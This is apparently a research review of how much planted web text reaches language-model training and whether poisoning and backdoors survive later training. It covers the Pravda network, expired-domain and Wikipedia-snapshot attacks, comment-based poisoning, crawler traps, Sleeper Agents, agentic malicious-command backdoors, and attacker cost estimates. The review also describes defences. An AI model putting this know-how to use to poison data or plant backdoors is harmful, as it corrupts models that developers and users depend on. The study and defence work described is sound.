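The Pravda network publishes enough articles that it could plausibly affect search results and training data. Its roughly 150 websites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to them in Wikipedia's references and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts.

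Few people seem to read the sites directly. The Decoder reports that one has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the network was aimed at chatbots rather than people and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers describe influencing chatbots only as the network's "potential intent" in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

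In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

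They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own audit was small and included only five of NewsGuard's questions. Because the two percentages come from different tests, the gap between them doesn't show that chatbots improved in the month between the audits.

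All 34 links appeared in answers about obscure claims, such as a story that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than successful grooming.

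Those explanations can both be true. A mass of articles should have the most influence in a data void, a subject with little competing clean data. The researchers doubt that the network aims for such voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of what Western media cover, but that material can still fill a void without being aimed at it. The results are good evidence against a general takeover of chatbots, though they are also roughly what one would expect from poisoning that works only on narrow targets.

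### Telling live search from training

Neither audit shows that the network changed what a model learned in training, because chatbots can also pick up false claims from web searches. An answer based on a web page can change the same day the page disappears from the search results, but a claim learned in training remains until the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

The Pravda links in the later audit almost certainly came from live search. Alyukov and colleagues used chatbots connected to search engines, asked for specific web addresses and found no made-up ones. NewsGuard also wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes that passage, although its headline refers to training data. Some of the 15 stories were only weeks old when NewsGuard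 published its audit, so most of the models had probably not trained on them.

The false answers are harder to trace, because 17 of the 21 contained no Pravda link. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers, while nearly all the links came from Copilot. The 17 answers might have come from other websites, the models' ordinary mistakes or something they learned in training. A better way to test whether training played a role would be to ask the same questions with search switched off, and compare models trained before and after the network began publishing in bulk.

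For chatbots that search, poisoned training data may be a smaller problem than malicious content in the pages they retrieve. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* similarly says that, for medical tools that retrieve documents, malicious instructions hidden in a retrieved page are often a more pressing risk than data poisoning.

DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 Pravda items in Common Crawl, which is better evidence of a possible route into training. These items would come to about 67 million tokens. That is more poison than Graf and colleagues used in any run, but its share of the example corpus is less than half their lowest rate. Whether to expect an effect therefore depends on whether the amount of poison or its share matters more, which their experiments did not establish.

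The items also cover many subjects. NewsGuard identified at least 207 false claims from the network. If the 40,000 items were divided evenly among those claims, each would have about 190, far fewer than the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues typically needed. In practice, the network will have repeated some claims much more than others, and many of its items may contain no false claim. But 190 articles could still outnumber the accurate pages about an obscure laboratory in Armenia.

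## How much planted text reaches the training run

DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 Pravda items in Common Crawl. Those items had passed only some of the steps between a web page and a trained model, and the later steps remove most crawled text.

### The steps as a product

Suppose an attacker tries to plant text on n pages. The expected number of times that the model trains on a planted text is

E = n × a × c × x × d × f × s × k.

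Each factor from a to s is the probability that text passes one step, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. The product of these factors is the inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in the final training corpus. The last factor, k, is the average number of times the model trains on each planted text that reaches the corpus.

| Factor | Meaning | What researchers have measured |
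|---|---|---|
| a | The attacker gets the text onto the page and it stays there | How many pages carry comments, but not how many planted comments moderators delete |
| c | A crawler stores the page while the text is on it | Only counts for a few known websites |
| x | The text survives the conversion of the page's HTML code into plain text | Rates for comments and advertisements |
| d | Deduplication, the removal of copies, spares the page | Effects on comments and on some machine-generated pages |
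| f | The page passes the filters | Rates for several public pipelines |
| s | The developer samples the page into the training mix | Totals for some models, but nothing specific to planted text |
| k | Number of times the model trains on the page | Averages for some models |

E is only an average. If an attacker expects 250 documents from pages on many unrelated websites, the actual number will usually be within about 30 of that. If all the pages are on one website, its owner can delete them all at once, or the crawler may never visit.

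### Datasets with known sources

Some dataset maintainers publish exactly which web addresses they use or when they copy them, which removes most of an attacker's uncertainty about whether planted text will get into the dataset. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to exploit this.

Large image datasets often contain only captions and the web addresses of the pictures. Anyone training on such a dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys them decides what those addresses return. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

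The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. All 1,000 images came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total.

This route affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands, so the researchers bought some expired domains, returned an error to every request and counted the visitors. They logged at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack on this dataset or a smaller one, and found none.

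The defence is to publish a cryptographic hash with each picture's address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash, so a downloader can discard pictures that no longer match. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish hashes. The most widely used download tool can check them, though the check is optional. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

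Checking hashes also throws away many harmless pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, and a hash check rejects those copies along with malicious replacements.

The other route is through Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of its live site and offers developers regular snapshots instead. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot schedule was regular enough for an outsider to time edits to it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records that well-timed edits could have altered the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

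Carlini et al. estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, but they made no edits themselves and expect bans and edit limits to stop an attacker well before that point. The figure also counts articles, not tokens, and an edit might change only one sentence. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pool, so an attacker who replaced every word in 6.5% of their articles would control only about 0.0026% of the pool's tokens. That is far too little to do general damage, but it could be a lot for an attack on a narrow target.

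Wikipedia could prevent most of this by copying articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be copied. Because volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to revert a bad edit, spreading a random-order snapshot over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from an edit made at an arbitrary moment. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either defence.

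Neither defence works for the web as a whole. An attacker can plant text before a crawler first visits the page, so there may be no clean original to compare it with, and no group of editors reviews changes to every website.

### How much crawled text developers discard

Text planted on the open web has to get through the developer's whole pipeline. The developers of Olmo 3, for example, kept less than 4% of the documents they took from Common Crawl. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar cuts for a newer language model, whose developers started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. The table follows the English text from that point, leaving out mathematics, code and science, which had separate pipelines.

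| Stage | Tokens left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| After removal of exact copies | 100.8 trillion | |
| Removal of near copies | 47.0 trillion | 53.4% |
| Rule-based filters | 14.9 trillion | 68.3% |
| Quality classifier | 6.7 trillion | 55.0% |

The final mix contained 5.5 trillion distinct tokens of English web text, and Beam trained on each of them 1.51 times on average. The developers repeated the pages they rated highest about twice. They used only part of their web text in other languages, which averaged 0.71 passes. The pool's 100.8 trillion English tokens became 8.3 trillion training tokens, so the combined value of d, f, s and k was about 0.08. For text with no copies elsewhere in the pool, it was closer to 0.18.

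*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one widely used set of rule-based filters left 13% of the tokens, before any deduplication or quality classifier was applied. The paper also found pretraining surprisingly resilient to low-quality data. If developers respond by filtering less, more planted text will get through.

The share of pages kept depends heavily on the pipeline. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through reproductions of three public pipelines. The FineWeb pipeline kept 8.7% of them, the pipeline for the older C4 corpus kept 15.3%, and the DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 0.2%. All three are for English text, but only 28.1% of the pages were in English, so the rates for English pages alone would be roughly 31%, 54% and 0.7%.

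At those rates, about 12,000 of the 40,000 English-language Pravda items would get through the FineWeb pipeline, 22,000 through C4's and fewer than 300 through DCLM-Baseline's. The true numbers could be lower if the network's sites publish many copies of the same article.

### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker who doesn't own a popular website can still post comments on one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often such a comment would reach a training corpus. Graf and colleagues worked on saved copies of pages to avoid posting on real websites. They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and processed the pages with the software used to build the Olmo 3 corpus.

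In 71.9% of cases, the comment was still there after the software had extracted the page's text. Rule-based filters then passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together the filters let through 5.5%. The overall estimate is therefore

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%.

Deduplication made no difference because it compared whole documents, and two different pages that share a comment aren't duplicates. A pipeline that also removed passages repeated across pages might catch identical comments.

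The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly improve survival. For a page known to carry comments, the chance of inclusion is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, which is close to the share of all crawled documents that the Olmo 3 developers kept.

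Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments when extracting text, or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Developers could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. Website owners could require commenters to have an account. The researchers did not test how well these measures work.

### Why advertisements fail

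Advertising networks also let outsiders put content on other people's websites, but that content almost never becomes part of the crawled text. A crawler like Common Crawl's stores the HTML that a website sends without running the programs in it, and the advertisements appear only when those programs run in a visitor's browser. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

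They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the programs. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them displayed their content in a separate frame that the surrounding page can't access. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers; it was either automatic topic suggestions from Google or stray code.

Effectively none of the text planted in advertisements reaches the training run, so buying more advertisements would not help an attacker. This result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which a website publishes as part of its own text.

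### How many pages 250 documents would take

If 0.13% of planted pages reach the training run, an attacker would have to plant about 190,000 to get in the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiments. Graf and colleagues put the likely range at 100,000 to 1 million and consider planting that many feasible with automated posting. Even 1 million is less than 0.05% of the pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl.

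An attacker who picked pages at random would need 190,000 attempts, 96.6% of which would fail because the page has no comments. Targeting only pages with comments would reduce that to about 6,300.

A stranger could not comment on many of those pages. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, had a form that anybody could use without an account. If an attacker can't post on the others, the number of random pages needed rises to more than 800,000. An attacker who can find the open forms would still need only about 6,300 pages, if these pages pass the filters as often as the rest.

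The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions. Its last two rows replace the 5.5% filtering rate with the rates *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports for all raw pages. These two rows are rough because the paper's rates come from a different sample and include text extraction.

| Assumption | Inclusion probability | Pages needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random crawled page | 0.13% | 190,000 |
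| Page known to carry comments | 4% | 6,300 |
| Random page, counting only open forms | 0.03% | more than 800,000 |
| Random page, C4 filters | 0.37% | 67,000 |
| Random page, DCLM-Baseline filters | 0.005% | 5.1 million |

A more basic problem with all these figures is that Graf and colleagues measured the inclusion rate with short, fluent comments, whereas the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments were long and partly gibberish. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain 12,500 tokens, while the backdoor documents contain 420,000. Matching that amount of text would take 8,400 comments and about 210,000 pages that carry comments. Nobody has shown whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more here.

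Longer comments full of gibberish might also fail filters that short, fluent ones pass. So 190,000 is not a reliable estimate of what a backdoor would take, even if 250 documents are enough for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

The estimate also leaves out several steps. Spam filters and moderators delete some comments before a crawler arrives. The calculation treats c as 1 because all the sampled pages were already in a crawl, but a real crawler might not return to a page for months, if at all. The developer may then leave the page out of the final mix. If any of these steps halves the chance of inclusion, the attacker needs twice as many pages. Repeated training has the opposite effect, because the model may be trained on a page from a favoured source more than once.

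### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text. They took pages that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages tested | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
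| Claim that one company is better than its rival | 300 | 65.3% |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger in a harmful exchange | 300 | 6.7% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the gibberish but left about two-thirds of the claims. The content of the harmful exchanges survived 70.0% of the time, usually without its trigger. A model that rephrases a paragraph is supposed to preserve its meaning, so it keeps false statements and drops meaningless strings.

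If a developer trained only on rewritten text, the inclusion probability for gibberish in comments would fall from 0.13% to about 0.0016%. An attacker would then have to plant gibberish on about 16 million random pages to get 250 such documents into the corpus. For claims, the probability would fall only to about 0.085%. These figures come from one rewriting model and one set of instructions. A developer who also trained on the original pages would lose much of the protection.

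### Planted text in real crawls

Most of these rates come from simulations, but a few campaigns have left traces that researchers can check. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Reddit posts for web addresses that serve junk to AI crawlers and found eight. Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 different junk documents from three of them. Nearly all the material at the other five was out of Common Crawl's reach for ordinary reasons. For example, one site blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its pages only in the visitor's browser.

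Nepenthes, a maze that traps crawlers, accounted for 495 of the 564 documents. Poison Fountain, a project to sabotage AI models, accounted for only 14, although its supporters reportedly aim to supply a terabyte a day. But the search covered only one public archive and addresses disclosed on Reddit. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, and so may crawls of other websites that pass on Poison Fountain's material. The total also excludes 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap, because no Reddit post had disclosed those sites.

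Deduplication worked well against one of the traps, which reused a small set of pages under many addresses. Common Crawl captured that trap 179 times but stored only 55 different documents. Deduplication removed only 16 of the 525 captures from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which generate new text for each address or request.

The filters did little to separate false material from true. Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb pipeline 13.0% of the time, C4's 50.8% and DCLM-Baseline's 0.1%. The filters removed it mostly because of its format, and they removed genuine technical documentation for the same reason. Poison Fountain's computer code passed a public code-filtering pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code. The researchers found defects in 66.5% of the code samples they checked by hand, and in 65.2% of those the pipeline kept. That pipeline takes its files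 from public code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code there.

The researchers also looked for planted text in FineWeb. Its crawls ended in June 2025, too early to include Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages by then. The two crawls that the researchers searched contained 36 of these pages, and one had made it into FineWeb, among more than 443 million documents. Their reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, which predicts 1.1 out of 36. The result is consistent with that prediction, but one page is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the true rate were 10%, there would be about a one in nine chance of finding one or none of the 36 pages in FineWeb.

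## What later training removes

A model can learn planted behaviour and lose it before anyone uses the model. Training continues after each poisoned document, and every later batch adjusts the parameters that hold the planted behaviour. Post-training then changes how the model answers questions in general.

How quickly a backdoor fades probably depends on whether the later training data is related to it. Unpoisoned web pages don't contain a made-up trigger, so training on them can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by happening to change the parameters it relies on.

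### More pretraining on clean text

Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia 6.9B, the existing model they had taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. They poisoned it with three mixtures, which varied in how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of that batch was poison. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean data alone for at least another 1,700 batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

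The three backdoors looked equally strong at the start, but their success rates declined slowly and at a different pace for each mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. A backdoor's success rate just after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. Souly and colleagues make no claim about which mixtures produce the longest-lasting backdoors, because they had only three data points.

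In a separate run, they added five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training and then completed the original schedule with clean data. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so going from 10 to 100 clean batches removed about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger had sometimes set off the backdoor, but clean training soon made this rare. That helps the attacker, because a tester is less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

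These tests were short compared with web-scale pretraining. A model halfway through the example corpus of 15 trillion tokens still has 7.5 trillion left to train on, about 2,100 times as many as in the 1,700-batch test.

### How quickly models forget

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied forgetting over longer runs, though not with backdoors. They planted multiple-choice questions from standard tests in the training data, then compared the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on similar ones it had never trained on. Higher accuracy on the planted questions means the model still benefits from having trained on them.

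Rarely repeated questions left the weakest traces. A model with 350 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens, scored 11 percentage points higher on questions that had appeared four times and 51 points higher on those that had appeared 144 times.

To measure how such traces fade, the researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. They divided the training into 15 stretches of 2.5 billion tokens and planted all the questions in the second. After one more stretch of clean data, the model still did better on the planted questions. After five, the gap had disappeared even for questions repeated 144 times.

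Bordt and colleagues found that a larger model, OLMo-7B, also forgot. They inserted each question four times partway through its training, which raised its accuracy on those questions by an average of 17 percentage points. After another 25,000 batches, or 13% of the remaining training, the model had lost 87% of that gain. A similar model with about a sixth as many parameters forgot to the same degree after about a sixth as many tokens.

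Models forgot questions from early in training most and evenly spaced questions least, even less than those concentrated near the end. Poison that reaches a corpus from many unrelated web pages would usually be spread out in this way. Forgetting also depended on new text. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying fresh ones, the gap stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

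Backdoors may behave differently. Bordt and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to random strings, which many backdoors use as triggers. They also tested memory of exact questions, whereas a set of poisoned documents teaches one association in many different contexts.

### An estimate from the training settings

Part of this forgetting comes from weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If λ is the weight decay and γ₁ to γₖ are the learning rates at the k steps after a certain batch, the share of that batch's adjustment that remains in the parameters is

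w = (1 − λγ₁)(1 − λγ₂) … (1 − λγₖ) ≈ exp( −λ(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₖ) ).

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, used a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.001 to 0.00001 along a cosine curve over about 122,000 steps. With these settings, weight decay would shrink an adjustment made a quarter of the way through pretraining to 4% of its original size by the end. An adjustment made halfway through would keep 31%, and one made three-quarters of the way through would keep 83%.

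Bordt and colleagues applied the formula to large models and concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, the first 10%. The method is rough. Models in their experiments forgot faster than the formula predicts, but an early batch can still influence the final model indirectly by changing the course of later training.

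### What forgetting does to the near-constant number

Under the earlier assumption that clean training shrinks a backdoor by a factor of e every T tokens, the number of poisoned documents needed depends on the corpus size, N, only through the ratio N/T. If T grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as the comparison of the two OLMo models suggests, this ratio is the same for all Chinchilla-optimal models. They would then all need the same number of poisoned documents, which is what Souly and colleagues found.

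A model trained on more tokens per parameter would need more poisoned documents. If T were 20 tokens per parameter, for instance, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, trained on about 113 tokens per parameter, would need about 3.6 times as many poisoned documents as a Chinchilla-optimal model, or about 900 instead of 250.

The value of T here is only an illustration. With this value, a model trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data would need 1.8 times as many documents as one trained on half the optimal amount. Souly and colleagues saw no clear effect of this kind, but their results varied enough to hide a difference this large.

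Many developers now finish pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which gives more weight to selected, high-quality text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* notes that nobody knows how this stage affects the persistence of poison.

### Four attacks followed through post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist in finished chatbots. They trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, were poisoned.

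Post-training had two stages and used no poisoned data. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Both stages covered helpfulness and safety.

The researchers called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both stages, compared with an unpoisoned model.

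| Goal | Needs a trigger | Result after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: answer with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, with gibberish in answer to up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction: repeat the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted; models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreaking: comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
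| Belief manipulation: prefer a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent shift in preference |

Safety training may have removed the jailbreaking backdoor because it dealt directly with harmful requests. Or the models may never have learned the backdoor properly. With the trigger present, they often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the models may not have been capable enough. The researchers could not measure most of the attacks properly before post-training, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

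The researchers also tested the denial-of-service attack at lower poison rates. Poisoning 0.01% of tokens gave results similar to poisoning 0.1%. The attack still clearly persisted at 0.001% (1 million tokens), but not at the next rate down, 0.0001% (100,000 tokens).

This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, in which 168,000 poisoned tokens (100 documents) failed and 420,000 (250 documents) succeeded. They measured their backdoor before any post-training, so post-training may not greatly increase the amount of poison needed to produce gibberish. The comparison is rough because the poisoned documents had different formats and the two teams defined success differently.

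### Why one corpus size says little about scale

Zhang and colleagues trained all five of their models on the same number of tokens, so their experiment can't show whether a larger corpus would need more poison.

The fixed corpus also makes it harder to isolate the effect of model size, because the smallest model had about 166 training tokens per parameter and the largest only 14. If models forget less when trained on fewer tokens per parameter, the larger ones could retain more poison for that reason alone.

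Bordt and colleagues saw a similar difference with their planted questions. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four repetitions of the questions gave the 124-million-parameter model a 5-point advantage and the 1.6-billion-parameter model a 20-point advantage.

In the poisoning experiment, larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction, but size had no clear effect on the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because they did not fully train their models. Their corpus was only about 5% of the dataset they drew it from.

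### Training against the planted behaviour

Much of the concern that safety training might leave backdoors in place comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They gave models backdoors, such as one that made them write insecure code when a trigger was present. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

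Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* after pretraining, by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The backdoor was the last thing the model learned before safety training, so there was no long stretch of clean pretraining to weaken it. The paper is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but it doesn't show that someone who only plants web pages could establish one.

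Souly and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained against the planted behaviour. Their backdoor made models answer in German, so they built a small dataset of German questions with English answers to stand in for safety training. In Pythia, 2,000 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 examples brought it below 30%.

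The 2,000 examples removed far more of Pythia's backdoor than billions of tokens of ordinary text had. But removing it was easier than it would be in real post-training, because the researchers knew what they had planted. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor exists would write examples that counter it only by luck, or if the attacker chose something that safety training already covers. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

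The same distinction may explain a result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning. Subsequent DPO on clean data deactivated it at all three model sizes tested, and the model's answers then scored about the same with the trigger as without it. The clean data taught the model to prefer harmless answers, so the later training worked directly against the harmful behaviour that the attacker wanted and the test measured.

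### Reinforcement learning and a malicious command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* added reinforcement learning to the sequence. In their main runs, the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data to plant a backdoor that makes the model issue a malicious command. They then put these models through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three runs.

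| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
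| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The test used a chat format that the pretrained models had not yet learned, so it missed much of what they had picked up. The rise after fine-tuning therefore doesn't mean that clean data strengthened the backdoor. In the three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the rate ranged from 1% to 85% after pretraining and was between 88% and 97% after all the later stages.

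Using 32 attempts also makes the final rates look high. On a single attempt with the file-path trigger, the smallest model issued the command 0.7% of the time, the middle one 10.9% and the largest 50.9%.

DPO hardly changed the results, probably because its examples concerned harmful conversations rather than commands. Reinforcement learning had at most a modest effect. It rewards or penalises what the model does, and the poisoned models essentially never issued the malicious command on clean test prompts. If the same was true during training, there were no malicious commands to penalise.

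Both stages were also small. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 single-turn tasks. Longer training on many kinds of agent work might disrupt the backdoor more, or it might leave it intact for the same reason.

The format of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The table covers the more effective of two formats. The other imitated conversations, like the poison Zhang and colleagues used, and with the file-path trigger it left the 4-billion-parameter model with a final rate of only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite a pattern learned from poisoned ones. But denial of service survived well in conversation format when Zhang and colleagues tested it, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Gibberish may be easier to learn and retain than a specific command.

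### Whether larger models keep more poison

The experiments disagree about the effect of model size, but they also differ in how much training each model had.

| Experiment | Goal | Training tokens per parameter, smallest to largest model | Larger models after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Four goals | 166 to 14 | More vulnerable to context extraction, no clear pattern otherwise |
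| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Malicious command | 167 to 25 | More vulnerable |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Preference for a company | 40 at every size | Kept less of the preference |

In the agent experiment, the largest model was the most vulnerable but also had the fewest training tokens per parameter, so the experiment can't rule out that the trend came from less forgetting during pretraining rather than from size. The researchers still expect models at commercial scale to be at least as vulnerable.

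In the company-preference experiment, which kept the ratio constant, instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the largest models. That preference had no trigger, so it affected ordinary answers, which instruction tuning changes a lot. A backdoor appears only in situations the tuning data don't cover. This could explain why the preference faded more than the backdoor, but not why it faded most in large models.

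The result also seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted preferences persist. Some of the conflict arises because Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable shift as persistence. The company preference also left small shifts after tuning, although in the larger models these were hard to distinguish from chance.

A better test would enlarge the corpus along with the model and measure the planted behaviour in the same format before and after post-training. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar test, in which developers plant harmless backdoors at several poison rates in their own large training runs and check which remain at the end.

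## Cost and effect compared on one corpus

In the example corpus of 15 trillion tokens, an attacker would need to poison hundreds of millions of documents to cause general damage, perhaps 10,000 to affect a narrow target, and perhaps 250 to plant a simple backdoor. The table is based on 10 billion documents of 1,500 tokens each, about the average length in Olmo 3's training mix. The count for general damage is higher than the earlier 425 million only because these documents are shorter.

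| Goal | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of tokens | Status of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage: a 5% error rate | 476 million | 714 billion | 4.8% | Derived for classifiers, extrapolated to language models |
| Narrow target: matching the clean data on an attribute that appears in one document per million | 10,000 | 15 million | 0.0001% | Derived from the mixture formula |
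| Backdoor: gibberish after a made-up trigger | 250 | 420,000 | 0.000003% | Measured up to 260 billion tokens, extrapolated to 15 trillion |

The number for the narrow target could be far off. Nightshade's images worked at about 2% of the competing clean data. If text behaved like images, that would be only 200 documents. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a claim, even though they added them at the end of training.

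Producing the text is the cheap part of an attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, put the price of smaller commercial models at under $1 per million tokens. At $1, the poison would cost about $714,000 for general damage, $15 for the narrow target and 42 cents for the backdoor. Their example is the price of text that a model reads. Text that it writes usually costs more, but even at ten times the price, the two smaller attacks would cost less than $200 each.

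Getting the text into the corpus is harder. If 0.13% of planted pages reach training, the backdoor takes about 190,000 pages and the narrow target takes 7.7 million. General damage takes 366 billion, more than the 252.6 billion documents that the Olmo 3 developers started with. These counts treat each planted comment as a full document, which makes them optimistic for the attacker, especially for general damage, where the amount of text matters.

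### What the attacker gets

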